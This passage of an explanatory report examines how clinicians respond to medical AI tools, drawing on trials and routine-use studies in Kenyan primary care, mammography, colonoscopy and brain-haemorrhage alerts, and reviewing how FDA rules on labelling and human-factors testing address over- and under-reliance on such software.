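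A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Since so little of the advice was bad, the main problem must have been that clinicians relied on it too little.

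The evidence doesn't show that the lack of coaching explains the lack of a patient benefit. The earlier study, which included coaching, also found no significant difference in how patients felt a week later (3.8% were no better with the tool and 4.3% without). In both studies, doctors who reviewed the records judged the decisions to be better with AI. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, and Agweyu and colleagues had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used the tool during the earlier study and kept what they had learned.

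### From the average to the next hospital

A confidence interval around a trial's average is often much too narrow as a forecast for a new site. Suppose the true effect differs from site to site with a standard deviation of τ, and the trial has estimated the average effect, *m*, with a standard error of *s*. The range likely to contain the true effect at the next similar site is roughly

m ± 1.96·√(s² + τ²)

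Recruiting more patients at the same sites reduces *s* but leaves τ unchanged. A very large trial can therefore give an almost exact estimate of the average but only a vague forecast for the next hospital.

The Kenyan trial is one of the few with enough sites to try the calculation. A separate analysis by clinic gave an average odds ratio of 0.76, with a 95% range of 0.50 to 1.12. Its best estimate of τ was 0.22 on the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios. For the next clinic, the formula gives a range of about 0.42 to 1.37, from a large benefit to a moderate harm. The estimate of τ is very uncertain, with a range of 0.01 to 0.67. If τ were 0.67, the range for the next clinic would be 0.19 to 3.0, too wide to help anyone decide whether to install the tool.

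Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because each clinic had only about 12 treatment failures on average and their model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, much like the correction Yu and colleagues applied to radiologists.

Nobody can do the calculation for MASAI. The women came from four screening sites, but the same group of radiologists in Malmö read all the mammograms, so the trial had only one group of users. The published confidence intervals account for how the results might have differed with other women, but not with other radiologists. LungIMPACT had five trusts, but one, Leicester, supplied 54% of the X-rays.

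Trials could show more about individual users than they do, depending on how they assign the AI. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so each one worked both with and without AI. The researchers could in principle calculate each radiologist's gain, but the estimates would be rough. The AI group's 338 cancers come to about 21 per radiologist, and chance alone would typically move that number by four or five. In the Kenyan studies, each clinician worked either with the tool or without it, so nobody can calculate individual gains. Researchers could still compare how widely error rates varied within each group, which would show whether the tool made clinicians' error rates more alike.

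Trials often omit even basic figures on use. Four of the randomised trials in *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* did not report how often clinicians followed the advice.

The formula also depends on the next site resembling the ones in the trial. Penda already had regular audits, feedback for clinicians and its own technical team. A rural public clinic without these could have more errors for the tool to catch but fewer people to make sure clinicians act on the alerts. The trial cannot show which would matter more.

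## Records from systems already in use

Once a device is on general sale, many more clinicians use it than any trial could recruit. Software logs, screening statistics and cancer registries can cover hundreds of these users over several years. But nobody assigned the AI at random, so the patients, clinicians and years with AI may differ in other ways from those without it.

### Early detection software in US mammography

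The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, a forerunner of today's detection software, in 1998. In 2001 US radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, put its cost to US healthcare at more than $400 million a year.

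Some early tests had been encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 experiment, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them cancers that earlier readers had passed as normal. They spotted these cancers in 42.1% of readings with the software and 32.2% without it. All 19 also recalled more women when they used the software, with relative increases ranging from 5% to 94%. They all saw the same software marks, so apart from some chance variation, this range must come from differences between the radiologists.

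Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read in practice between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with the software and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result.

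Radiologists who use such software may differ from those who don't, so Lehman and colleagues also compared 107 radiologists' readings with the software to the same radiologists' readings without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it, and the odds ratio was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). The difference is large but based on few cases. The typical radiologist in this group used the software for 93% of mammograms, which left only 45,990 readings without it. At the study's overall cancer rate, those readings would include about 230 cancers, about 24 of them missed. Some of the radiologists also used the software at one site and worked without it at another, so differences between the sites may have contributed to the difference in sensitivity.

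The number of false marks helps explain why the software did so little good. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if the software raised sensitivity by 20%, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To benefit, a radiologist would have to act on the mark on that cancer and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Omission errors might explain a fall in sensitivity. In an earlier reader study they cite, radiologists were less likely to act on some visible lesions if the software had not marked them.

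*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes two earlier studies of US practice that were also discouraging. One found lower overall accuracy with the software, and the other found more recalls with no gain in sensitivity. In The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Joshua Fenton, who led the first study, called for an end to the payments, 17 years after the software came on the market.

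### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

Results for modern AI are better. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). The study, called PRAIM, tested software from Vara, and some Vara employees co-wrote the paper. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

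Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose the AI viewer or an ordinary one. Eisemann and colleagues counted a mammogram as AI-supported if at least one of the two used the AI viewer.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose a viewer, which made the AI and control groups much harder to compare. Some read the normal-tagged mammograms with the AI viewer and then switched to the ordinary one for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images together for part of the study, and because marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in the other when colleagues met to discuss a case. As a result, 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group had the tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

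Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis. They estimated how likely each set of readers was to use the AI viewer for a mammogram with a given tag, and weighted each mammogram by its chance of being in the other group. Suppose two radiologists use the AI viewer for 90 of 100 normal-tagged mammograms. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 9.

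| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Weighting raised the gain in detection from about 8% to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and removed the increase in recalls. Some correction was clearly necessary, but the size of these changes shows that the conclusion depends heavily on it. The weights also favour radiologists who switched between viewers and almost exclude those who always or never used the AI, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a hospital where everyone must use it.

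The groups may still have differed after weighting. Among mammograms without the "normal" tag, the AI rated 3.7% highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The difference is small, and adjusting for the readers may have corrected for it.

The software's logs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the statistical weighting. Radiologists saw the safety-net alert for 2,233 mammograms and changed their assessment of 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the weighted gain of 1.0. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

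### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine use

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software draws boxes around suspected growths on the live video. Researchers usually measure its benefit by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so its accuracy (*a* in the equation for assisted accuracy) depends partly on how carefully the doctor inspects the bowel.

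Randomised trials generally show a clear gain in detection. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 trials in which detection rose from 36.7% to 44.7%. Sánchez describes two prominent trials with gains of about 14 and 9 percentage points.

Several studies closer to ordinary practice found much smaller effects. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada where AI made almost no difference. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted polyps (growths of any kind) of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas. Only the less experienced doctors,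 who had done 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer, found significantly more polyps with AI.

| Study | Colonoscopies | Detection without AI | Detection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial described by Sánchez | 685 | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Second trial described by Sánchez | 1,058 | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Trial in an everyday setting | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 1,329 | 31.9% | 39.5% |
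| Norway, experienced doctors | 2,163 | 28.3% | 26.7% |

Experience probably explains part of the disagreement. The doctors in the everyday trial and in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* were experienced, and neither trial found a benefit. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* found no significant rise in the detection rate overall but some benefit for junior doctors. However, a high starting rate doesn't rule out a large gain. Doctors in the first trial that Sánchez describes had a detection rate of 40.4% without AI and still had the largest gain in the table.

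Differences between products explain less. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 trials, estimates that ENDO-AID raises detection by 26% in relative terms, CAD EYE by 18% and GI Genius by 15%. The Norwegian doctors used GI Genius. A 15% increase for the experienced group would have meant an odds ratio of about 1.22, which is above the observed 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The same product therefore seems to have helped these doctors less than it helped those in the trials.

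Results also depend on what researchers count. In the first trial that Sánchez describes, most of the gain was in adenomas of 5 mm or less, many of which the Norwegian measure would have ignored. The value of finding more of these small adenomas is uncertain. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, AI also leads doctors to remove 11–39% more harmless polyps, and no trial has yet shown that using AI prevents bowel cancer.

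Chance could explain some of the apparent conflict. The everyday trial had only 497 patients, so its rough 95% range runs from 8 points worse to 9 points better, which includes the meta-analysis's average gain of 8 points. The 2026 review also mentions a large trial in which the benefit persisted in routine practice, so ordinary working conditions don't always remove it.

Doctors in trials may also behave differently because they can see whether the AI is on. They might search harder on days with AI, or less hard on days without it. None of these studies can test that directly.

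Pedersen and colleagues also published each doctor's results, which few studies do. Without AI, detection rates ranged from 11.6% to 46.2% across doctors, although the doctors saw different patients. With AI, all seven less experienced doctors improved, by 1 to 14 percentage points. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse, with changes ranging from an 8-point fall to an 8-point rise. Most doctors performed only about 100 colonoscopies per phase, so chance alone could produce a similar spread of changes within each group.

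### Detection after doctors have got used to AI

Regular use of AI might also change how well doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), using four Polish centres that introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

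Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

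Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at another. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the biggest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression to the mean might explain the differences between centres, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, since the study didn't select centres for their high rates.

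Changes in the patients don't readily explain the fall either. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the odds ratio almost unchanged, at 0.69. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing in 37% of cases, so the two groups might have differed in ways that nobody could adjust for.

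A more serious objection is that doctors' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, and the researchers had no data on how long the inspections took. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

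It would also be surprising if such experienced doctors lost a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that these doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over so short a period. They use this to discount other changes over time, but it is also a reason to doubt a real loss of skill. A lapse in attention on days without AI seems more plausible, and might be easier to reverse. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

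Other studies have not found the same decline. In Norway, the odds ratio of detection for experienced doctors after the AI was removed, compared with before they had it, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which suggests a smaller fall than in Poland, or none. Both studies may be right, since the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it, and the Norwegian measure left out the smallest polyps. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates seemed to improve.

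Less experienced doctors might fail to develop a skill rather than lose one. In Norway, their odds ratio was 1.03 after the AI was removed, about 17 months after the first phase. Because they might have been expected to improve over that time, the result is some evidence that AI held them back, but it is weak because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, suggest a more favourable interpretation. Doctors who leave some of the searching to AI may put more effort into other tasks, such as getting the whole bowel wall on camera. If so, they might be expected to do better with AI than they did before it. But the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, no improvement on the 28.4% before AI was introduced.

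Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because it has already made doctors worse on the days without it. In the Polish data, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% when compared with procedures done without it in the same three months, but to lower detection by about 3 points when compared with the period before AI. This effect could occur only where doctors had used AI for some time, and the Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that it isn't general. In the reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish team describes its work as "hypothesis-generating".

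Any loss of unaided skill would matter most when the AI is wrong. A doctor who finds fewer growths without the software will probably also find fewer of the growths it misses, so *w* would fall even if *r* did not.

### Brain-haemorrhage alerts in teleradiology

Surveys and interviews with clinicians who use these devices can show why they respond as they do. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists in a US network that reads scans remotely. The radiologists used CINA, an FDA-cleared program that checks head CT scans for bleeding, and could see its marks while they read.

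False alarms were the main complaint. Only 12 of the 65 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 said the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Several blamed harmless calcium deposits or movement during the scan. Among specialists in brain imaging, 52% said the false alarms outweighed the benefits, compared with 24% of the others, perhaps because the specialists needed less help.

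Half of the radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only 2 of the 65 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If they behaved this way, the AI would hardly ever change a decision, and they would be about as accurate with it as without it. But 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, so the software seems to have influenced them more than one would expect from their answers about trust.

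Only four radiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly when the AI marked it negative. This is somewhat reassuring, but people may not notice that they are searching less carefully. The survey did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether these radiologists missed bleeds because of the software.

The software also fitted poorly into the radiologists' work. Only seven said it saved them time on a scan, and some said its output arrived after they had dictated their report. About a third felt legally vulnerable when they overrode it, and one feared that the AI could "frame" them. A radiologist with this worry might order another scan or ask a colleague about a flag they believe is false, which would protect the radiologist but take more time.

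### What incident reports capture

In the US, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but individual clinicians can choose whether to report. The rules count user error as a possible cause. This system works best for visible failures, such as software that crashes, attaches a result to the wrong patient or stops sending alerts.

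Mistaken reliance is much harder to detect. Suppose a program with a sensitivity of 90% misses a cancer, and the radiologist then misses it too. The program has not malfunctioned, because its makers stated that it would miss one cancer in ten. Another hospital may find the cancer a year later. Anyone who investigates will find a report signed by the radiologist, but may find no record of what the AI showed or whether the radiologist looked at it. They will probably treat the case as an ordinary missed diagnosis.

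Even a perfect record of one case often can't show whether the AI caused the mistake. Suppose radiologists use this program to screen a million women, 5,000 of whom have cancer, and it misses 500 of the cancers. If the radiologists responded as the readers in the Nottingham mammography experiment did, they would miss 145 of those 500 without AI and 305 with it. The AI would have caused 160 extra missed cancers, but nobody could tell which of the 305 they were.

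Under-reliance is even harder to find in incident reports. When a clinician dismisses a correct alert, the device has worked correctly, so the hospital has no reason to report it as faulty. The Nairobi clinics kept detailed logs, but researchers still couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the red alerts for the baby who died.

Incident reports also don't show how often each device was used, so they can't be turned into error rates. Ten reports about one product and two about another could mean that the first is more dangerous, that more hospitals use it, or that its users are more willing to report. Clinicians who fear blame for overriding or following an AI have a reason not to report errors. A low number of reports is therefore very weak evidence that people rarely misuse a device.

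### Separating users from patients, software and time

When accuracy changes after a hospital starts using AI, users are only one possible cause. The equation for assisted accuracy shows what investigators would need to know. If Δ means the change between two periods and a bar means the average of the two, then

ΔT = (r̄ − w̄)·Δa + ā·Δr + (1 − ā)·Δw

The first term is the effect of a change in the AI's accuracy, which can come from new software or different patients. The other two terms reflect how clinicians respond to right and wrong outputs, although harder cases can also lower *r* and *w*.

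Clinician B from the earlier example has an *r* of 0.92, a *w* of 0.70 and an AI that is right 90% of the time. Her accuracy would fall by about 4 points if the AI's accuracy dropped to 72%, if her *r* fell by 4.4 points, or if her *w* fell by 40 points. A hospital that recorded only her final decisions couldn't tell which of these had happened. It would need the AI's output for each patient, her decision and the eventual diagnosis. To measure any change in her first impressions, it would also need a record of what she thought before she saw the output, which the PRAIM logs captured for safety-net alerts.

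One way to remove users from the comparison is to run the AI silently, with no effect on care. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography AI this way on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites. The system needed new thresholds because the incoming data differed from the earlier data, a difference that clinicians' reactions to the AI could not have caused.

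A hospital that keeps its images can compare software versions fairly easily by running the old and new versions on the same patients' images. This won't show whether clinicians trusted the new version more. The hospital must also know which version produced each output. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM, including three changes to the AI models, so the study's result is an average over several versions.

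Differences in patient mix are harder to deal with. Researchers can adjust for age or breast density, but not for an unrecorded suspicion that led a radiologist to choose one viewer over another. Comparing the same clinicians with and without AI removes stable differences in their skill, but the bias from how they choose which cases to read with AI remains. Randomly assigning the AI by case or by day would remove that bias.

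Studying a trend over time requires a comparison group from the same period, but clinicians who use AI on some days may work differently on days without it. The Polish study had this problem. Records from similar centres that had no AI during those six months would have helped to show whether detection was falling there too.

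## What regulators require labels to say

US law requires a device's labelling to include adequate directions for use, meaning ones that a layperson could follow safely. Most AI devices for clinicians are exempt because they are prescription devices. The manufacturer must instead give licensed practitioners the information they need to use the device safely, including its hazards and the precautions to take. The exemption makes sense for equipment that doctors learn to use during their training, but they don't learn in medical school how often a particular program misses a small bleed, or how likely they are to miss the bleed when the program does.

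More specific requirements depend on the type of device. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only the general controls that apply to all devices, and class III devices usually need full premarket approval. Most AI devices are in class II, for which general controls are not enough. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the FDA can add special controls for these devices, such as performance standards and surveillance after they go on sale. It writes these controls for one type of device at a time, so two AI products can face quite different requirements for labels and user testing.

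### Colonoscopy detection software

The FDA created a category for colonoscopy detection software in April 2021, when it authorised GI Genius, the product that the Norwegian doctors later used. The order in the Federal Register (2023) lists wrong results "due to user overreliance on the device" as a risk to health, to be reduced through labelling and a usability assessment. The label must include "[w]arnings to avoid overreliance on the device" and make clear that the software does not diagnose growths or replace clinical decisions.

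Manufacturers must show through clinical testing that the device works as intended under expected conditions, and through a usability assessment that users can operate it safely and correctly. Separate tests cover the algorithm's standalone performance, any delay in the video and any loss of image quality.

However, the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the warning reduces over-reliance. A doctor could operate the software perfectly in a usability test and still search less carefully wherever no box appears. The order also doesn't mention under-reliance, although a doctor who ignores a correct box may leave a growth in place.

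The label must summarise the clinical results with confidence intervals. These show how uncertain the average is but give little information about how much doctors differ. In the Norwegian study, some experienced doctors did better with GI Genius and others did worse. A label that reported only the average change, with its confidence interval, would meet the requirement.

### Four rules for radiology software

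US federal regulations have separate rules for detection, diagnostic, triage and combined software in radiology. The current text is in the eCFR, the regulations' online edition.

For detection and diagnostic software, test results must show that the device "improves reader performance", so an accurate algorithm is not enough if radiologists do no better with it. The detection rule is more flexible about how manufacturers show this. It allows standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study "as applicable", so a manufacturer might be able to argue that it doesn't need a full reader study.

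Manufacturers of triage software must show "effective triage", for example a shorter wait before a radiologist reads an urgent scan, and must also test the algorithm alone. They don't have to show that radiologists read scans more accurately with the software, because its purpose is only to reorder the queue. But a radiologist who assumes an unflagged scan is normal may miss something, and a test of waiting times would not detect that.

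The rule for combined detection and diagnostic software, which the FDA published in its current form in June 2025, has the strictest requirements about users. The readers in the test must resemble the intended users in "clinical training, certification, and years of experience". The label must break down the results by relevant factors, such as "user experience". The corresponding examples in the other three rules are lesions, organs, disease stages and imaging equipment.

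Even this breakdown could miss most of the variation. Suppose five junior readers each gain 4 points of sensitivity from a device, while five senior readers change by +14, +9, +4, −1 and −6 points. Both groups gain 4 points on average, so a table of results by experience would not show that the groups differ or that two senior readers got worse. This is a realistic concern because Yu and colleagues found that years of experience did not reliably predict which radiologists benefited from AI.

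All four rules require warnings about situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients. A colonoscopy program must also carry a warning about over-reliance, but none of these four rules mentions it, so a mammography program need not, even though some of the clearest evidence of clinicians following wrong outputs comes from mammography.

The FDA has asked for more where the user's skill plainly affects the result. Another radiology rule from June 2025 covers software that guides the person taking an image. The manufacturer must measure performance in "a representative user population" and test whether its training programme works. The label must summarise the clinical testing, including the human factors data. Interpreting an AI output also takes skill, so the agency could reasonably impose similar requirements on detection software.

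### Skin-lesion devices

In March 2026 the FDA moved a group of skin-cancer devices from class III to class II (*General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, 2026). These devices use software to classify suspicious skin lesions. Dermatologists use the two existing products, MelaFind and Nevisense, for extra information when considering a biopsy.

The evidence must show that users with the device diagnose lesions more accurately than users without it. The software alone must also detect at least 90% of the lesions most likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure. A human factors assessment must show that the intended users can use the device safely. The label must identify the risks of misinterpreting the output and describe the training that users need.

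The manufacturer must also demonstrate the device's precision "across operators and challenging use conditions". This comes close to requiring manufacturers to measure human-factors variance, but it concerns the device's performance. If two dermatologists examine the same mole with the device and get the same score, the device is precise, even if one orders a biopsy and the other sends the patient home. The label must summarise the standalone and clinical tests, but the order doesn't explicitly require the label to include the precision results.

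The FDA acknowledged that users' accuracy with a device may change over time or differ from what studies before sale had shown. An expert panel had raised similar concerns in July 2022, and most of its members thought the agency needed more information about performance in practice before it could write adequate special controls. The FDA disagreed, but it added a requirement for surveillance after sale, which it can waive if the data from before sale are good enough.

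The FDA expects manufacturers to enrol the last patient in the surveillance study within 36 months of agreeing a protocol, so dermatologists could use a device for more than three years before the final results are available.

Some commenters wanted the rule to cover devices for general practitioners too. The FDA refused, partly because "different users present different risks", and limited the intended users to doctors trained in diagnosing and managing skin cancer. Restricting who uses a device can reduce variation between users, but specialists still vary, and a label alone can't stop someone outside the intended group from using the device.

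### The draft guidance on AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for all types of AI devices. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes the guidance's recommendations on users. Henry and Forton are consultants at Emergo by UL, which advises device manufacturers.

The draft recommends that labelling state that the device uses AI and explain what the AI does, its inputs and outputs, and the model's limitations. It includes a sample "model card", a short standard summary of this information. A buyer could use such cards to compare two products without searching through both sets of instructions.

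The recommendations on risk cover both over-reliance and under-reliance. Manufacturers should consider what might happen if users lack information, misunderstand it or misuse it. Henry and Forton expect this to lead to new safeguards, such as displaying the AI's confidence and requiring the user to check the output when confidence is low.

User testing should cover the "human-AI team". For example, the manufacturer of a sepsis prediction tool should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and what confidence level the AI assigned to it. Manufacturers should also test whether users recognise when to question or override an output. In some cases they may need to compare clinicians using the AI device with clinicians using a similar device without AI.

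These tests would come much closer than a standard usability test to measuring *r* and *w*, a clinician's chances of deciding correctly when the output is right and when it is wrong. But the manufacturer would have to include enough wrong outputs to measure *w*. If each participant saw four of them, one person's score could easily be 25 percentage points too high or too low by chance. Such a test could reveal a common misunderstanding but could not reliably show which users were most at risk.

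The guidance was still a draft 21 months after publication. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the FDA made finishing it one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that meets the underlying legal requirements.

### When manufacturers must submit user tests

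In May 2026 the FDA completed separate guidance on human factors for medical devices in general. It covers the evidence that manufacturers should include when they apply to sell a device. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains the guidance's three categories of application.

| Category | What the manufacturer should submit |
|---|---|
| 1 (modified devices only) | A conclusion and brief summary of the human factors evaluation |
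| 2 | An explanation of why there are no critical tasks, or why a modification neither adds nor affects any |
| 3 | A full human factors report, including test results from users |

A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if a user did it wrongly or failed to do it. A manufacturer finds the right category by working through a flowchart. At point A, it determines whether the application is for a change to an existing device. If so, at point B it determines whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. At point C, it determines whether the device has critical tasks or, for a modified device, whether the change adds or affects any.

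In the 2022 draft, a "yes" at point C led straight to category 3. The final version adds point D, where the manufacturer considers whether user-test data are still necessary, based on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing safeguards.

Point D could make it easier for manufacturers of detection software to avoid submitting new tests. Radiologists have seen boxes on images for more than two decades, and a box is simple to display. Lenz reports that the FDA's examples of complexity are devices that users must program, monitor or maintain, and systems with many steps. But the difficult part of using detection software is deciding whether the box is right. Henry and Forton note that the draft AI guidance recommends testing how users interpret outputs even when the device is simple to operate, so manufacturers may get different advice from the two documents.

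Point B may also let some important changes through. In Gerke and colleagues' example, a retrained alert warns doctors earlier, which might lead them to doubt it. The alert could keep the same screen, users and instructions, so the application could fall into category 1 unless the manufacturer or the FDA treats the earlier warning as a change in use.

The FDA may ask for more than the flowchart suggests. Lenz says that reviewers generally expect to see human factors results, and advises companies to have them ready even if they conclude that they don't have to submit them. Inspectors could also ask for them later. The official notice, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), says the agency did not generally expect the newly recommended information in applications received before 1 August 2026, so the first devices to go through the new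 process may have reached hospitals only recently.

These tests are also too small to measure error rates precisely. An older FDA guidance document, which the new one complements, recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one user in ten would make a particular serious mistake, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of including at least one such user. A test of this size is therefore useful for discovering a problem, but if one of the 15 makes the mistake, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 32%.

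### Advice that falls outside the device rules

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support concerns which programs count as devices. In the September 2022 version it replaced, the FDA warned that automation bias was more likely when a program gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Giving a single answer could therefore make a program a device.

The agency has since relaxed this position. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. It still describes automation bias as a risk.

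A program outside the device rules needs no special controls or reader study, so the main protection is the clinician's ability to review the basis for its advice. The FDA recommends explaining the program's purpose, intended users, inputs, method and limitations. But a clinician who can review the basis may not do so, or may not notice a mistake. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not reduce the harm from a biased AI.

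### The attempt to exempt radiology AI from review

In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt many radiology AI products from 510(k) review. The exemption would have covered all four types of software described above. To qualify, a manufacturer would have needed an earlier clearance for a related product, which for triage software had to be another triage product. The existing special controls would still have applied.

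The petition also offered some protections that the current rules lack. The American College of Radiology (2026), the professional body for US radiologists, lists them in its comments. Users would have been able to open the instructions from within the software. Manufacturers would have had to monitor performance after sale and supply the device only to sites with a training programme for it. The main users would have had to be qualified to interpret the images without AI.

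Harrison.ai's main argument was that each delay denies patients access to software that might find their disease earlier. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, far less than in Europe, the UK and the Asia-Pacific region. It also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033.

Most comments to the FDA opposed the petition, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Radiologists consulted by the American College of Radiology worried that hospitals would have to check devices themselves without payment. Large institutions might manage, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. The public would also lose the 510(k) summaries, which the College describes as the main public source of information on a device's performance and limitations.

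The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before it would have been granted automatically under the law for lack of a response. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency considered the exemption unlawful and against the public interest. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the FDA was concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

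The dispute was partly about whether users notice an AI's mistakes. When the FDA considers an exemption, one factor is whether users would readily detect a change that affected safety before it caused harm, or, alternatively, whether the change would not materially increase the risk. The petition argued that radiologists would detect such changes by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis often isn't available in time. For example, a radiologist who sees a suspicious mark on a mammogram may need a biopsy to find out whether it is cancer.

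The experiments with wrong advice support the FDA on this point. In the Nottingham study, readers had the images in front of them and still missed cancers they had found unaided. A radiologist might notice a sudden surge in false marks, but a gradual rise in missed cancers would be much harder to notice.

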